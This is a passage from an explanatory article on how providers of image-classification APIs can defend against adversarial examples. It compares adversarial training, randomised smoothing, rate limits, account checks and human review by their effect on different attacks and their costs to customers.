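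The ImageNet network had trained against changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, and its protection weakened quickly beyond that.

| Perturbation limit | DPAttack's success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 28.0% |
| 0.05 | 50.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% |

A provider therefore has to guess how large a change attackers will make. Fu and colleagues add that adversarial training often generalises poorly to attacks the model hasn't seen. These could include the blurring and rotation used by the spammers described earlier. Training on blurred and rotated pictures would probably do more to stop those spammers.

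Adversarial training can also help against transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made with several other networks, then attacked it with images made on a surrogate not used in the training. At ε = 0.05, the success rate of the fast gradient sign method fell from 73.8% to 14.4%. The network's error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, so honest customers would have seen nearly twice as many mistakes. The attack may have added few mistakes, since its remaining success rate was about the same as the new error rate on unaltered pictures.

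The provider also pays more for training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes networks trained with a three-step attack, so each update took roughly four gradient computations instead of one. If computing made up half of the $1 million training cost in the earlier example, the total would rise to $2.5 million, and the provider would need to sell 2.5 billion queries instead of one billion to recover it.

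### What can a provider guarantee?

A good result against AutoAttack means only that those attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed. RobustBench accepts models with proven guarantees but focuses on tests of this kind. Certified robustness offers a proof instead. For a picture x and a radius r, it guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

For a linear classifier, the radius r is the size of the sum divided by the total size of the weights. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the three-pixel classifier has a radius of 0.75/3.5, or about 0.214, and the white-box attack failed below this same value. The adversarially trained version would have a radius of 0.3.

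Deep networks are much harder to analyse. One practical method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The service makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half, the guaranteed radius in L2 distance is

r = ν · Φ⁻¹(p),

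where ν is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the service can only estimate p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

With ν = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32, which is small for a photograph with 150,528 values. Changing every value by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of about 19, or 60 times the radius, so the guarantee would not cover most of the attacks described here. It also doesn't ensure that the original label was right.

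Smoothing is also expensive. At the earlier serving cost of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, classifying 1,000 noisy copies of an image would cost the provider 50 cents, while the customer pays 0.15 cents for the label. The provider could use fewer copies, but this would make its estimate of p less reliable and weaken the guarantee.

### Will customers accept lower accuracy?

Most customers rarely face an attack but notice ordinary mistakes every day. Whether a customer should accept a robust model's lower accuracy depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is an attack, and the robust model is five percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures but 60 points more accurate on attacks. For every million pictures, it makes 49,950 more ordinary mistakes and stops 600 more attacks. It is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 83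 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

A photo archive would have no reason to accept that trade, but a bank checking identities might accept it, because one impostor could cost it far more than 83 repeated checks. Customers could also use both models. A marketplace, for example, could use the ordinary model to tag pictures for search and the robust one to decide which pictures to ban.

### Accounts, limits, prices and people

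A provider can make replacement accounts more expensive for an attacker, without changing the model or its answers, by asking for a phone number or payment card. If each account cost $10 instead of $1, the account costs of Chen and colleagues' most effective attack would rise from $97 to $970. Asking for these details would also put off some honest developers who just want to try the service, so the provider could offer a small allowance to anyone and require the details only from those who want more.

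Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries. If new accounts could send 100 pictures a day, a 5,000-query attack would take 50 days on one account, but DPAttack, which needs about 20, could still finish on the first day. Customers with large archives would need a higher limit from the start.

Higher prices are a poor defence. To make 20 queries cost $10, the provider would have to charge 50 cents a picture. An honest customer with 100,000 pictures a month would then pay $50,000 instead of about $150.

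Human review can stop an adversarial example however the attacker made it, because a person still sees the weapon in the picture. At an assumed five cents a picture, reviewing the least certain 2% of a million pictures would cost $1,000, compared with about $1,500 for the API to label all million. The reviewed pictures would often include adversarial examples that lie just past the decision boundary, but others could avoid review, so providers have good reason to check some confident answers at random too. Review also delays honest uploads and exposes staff to disturbing pictures.

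### Which defence affects which attack?

The table compares the defences by the kind of attack each affects.

| Defence | Score-based attacks | Label-only attacks | Transfer attacks | Main cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or rounded scores | Slows them | No effect | No effect | Less useful scores |
| Random noise | Slows them | Little effect on DPAttack | Probably little effect | Some wrong labels |
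| Misleading scores | Slows them | No effect | No effect | Unreliable confidence |
| Query history | Detects many | Detects many | No effect | False alarms |
| Adversarial training | Reduces success | Reduces success | Reduces success | Lower accuracy |
| Certified robustness | Blocks small changes | Blocks small changes | Blocks small changes | Lower accuracy, higher prices |
| Account checks and rate limits | Make long searches dearer | Make long searches dearer | Little effect | Inconvenience and delay |
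| Human review | Catches some results | Catches some results | Catches some results | Delay and staff costs |

Query history can't reveal a transfer attack, so Chen and colleagues combined their detector with the network they had trained to resist transfer. The Boundary Attack still succeeded 95% of the time against the combination, but it triggered an average of 391 alarms per success, up from 288. Closing an account after each alarm would make the attack expensive unless new accounts were nearly free.
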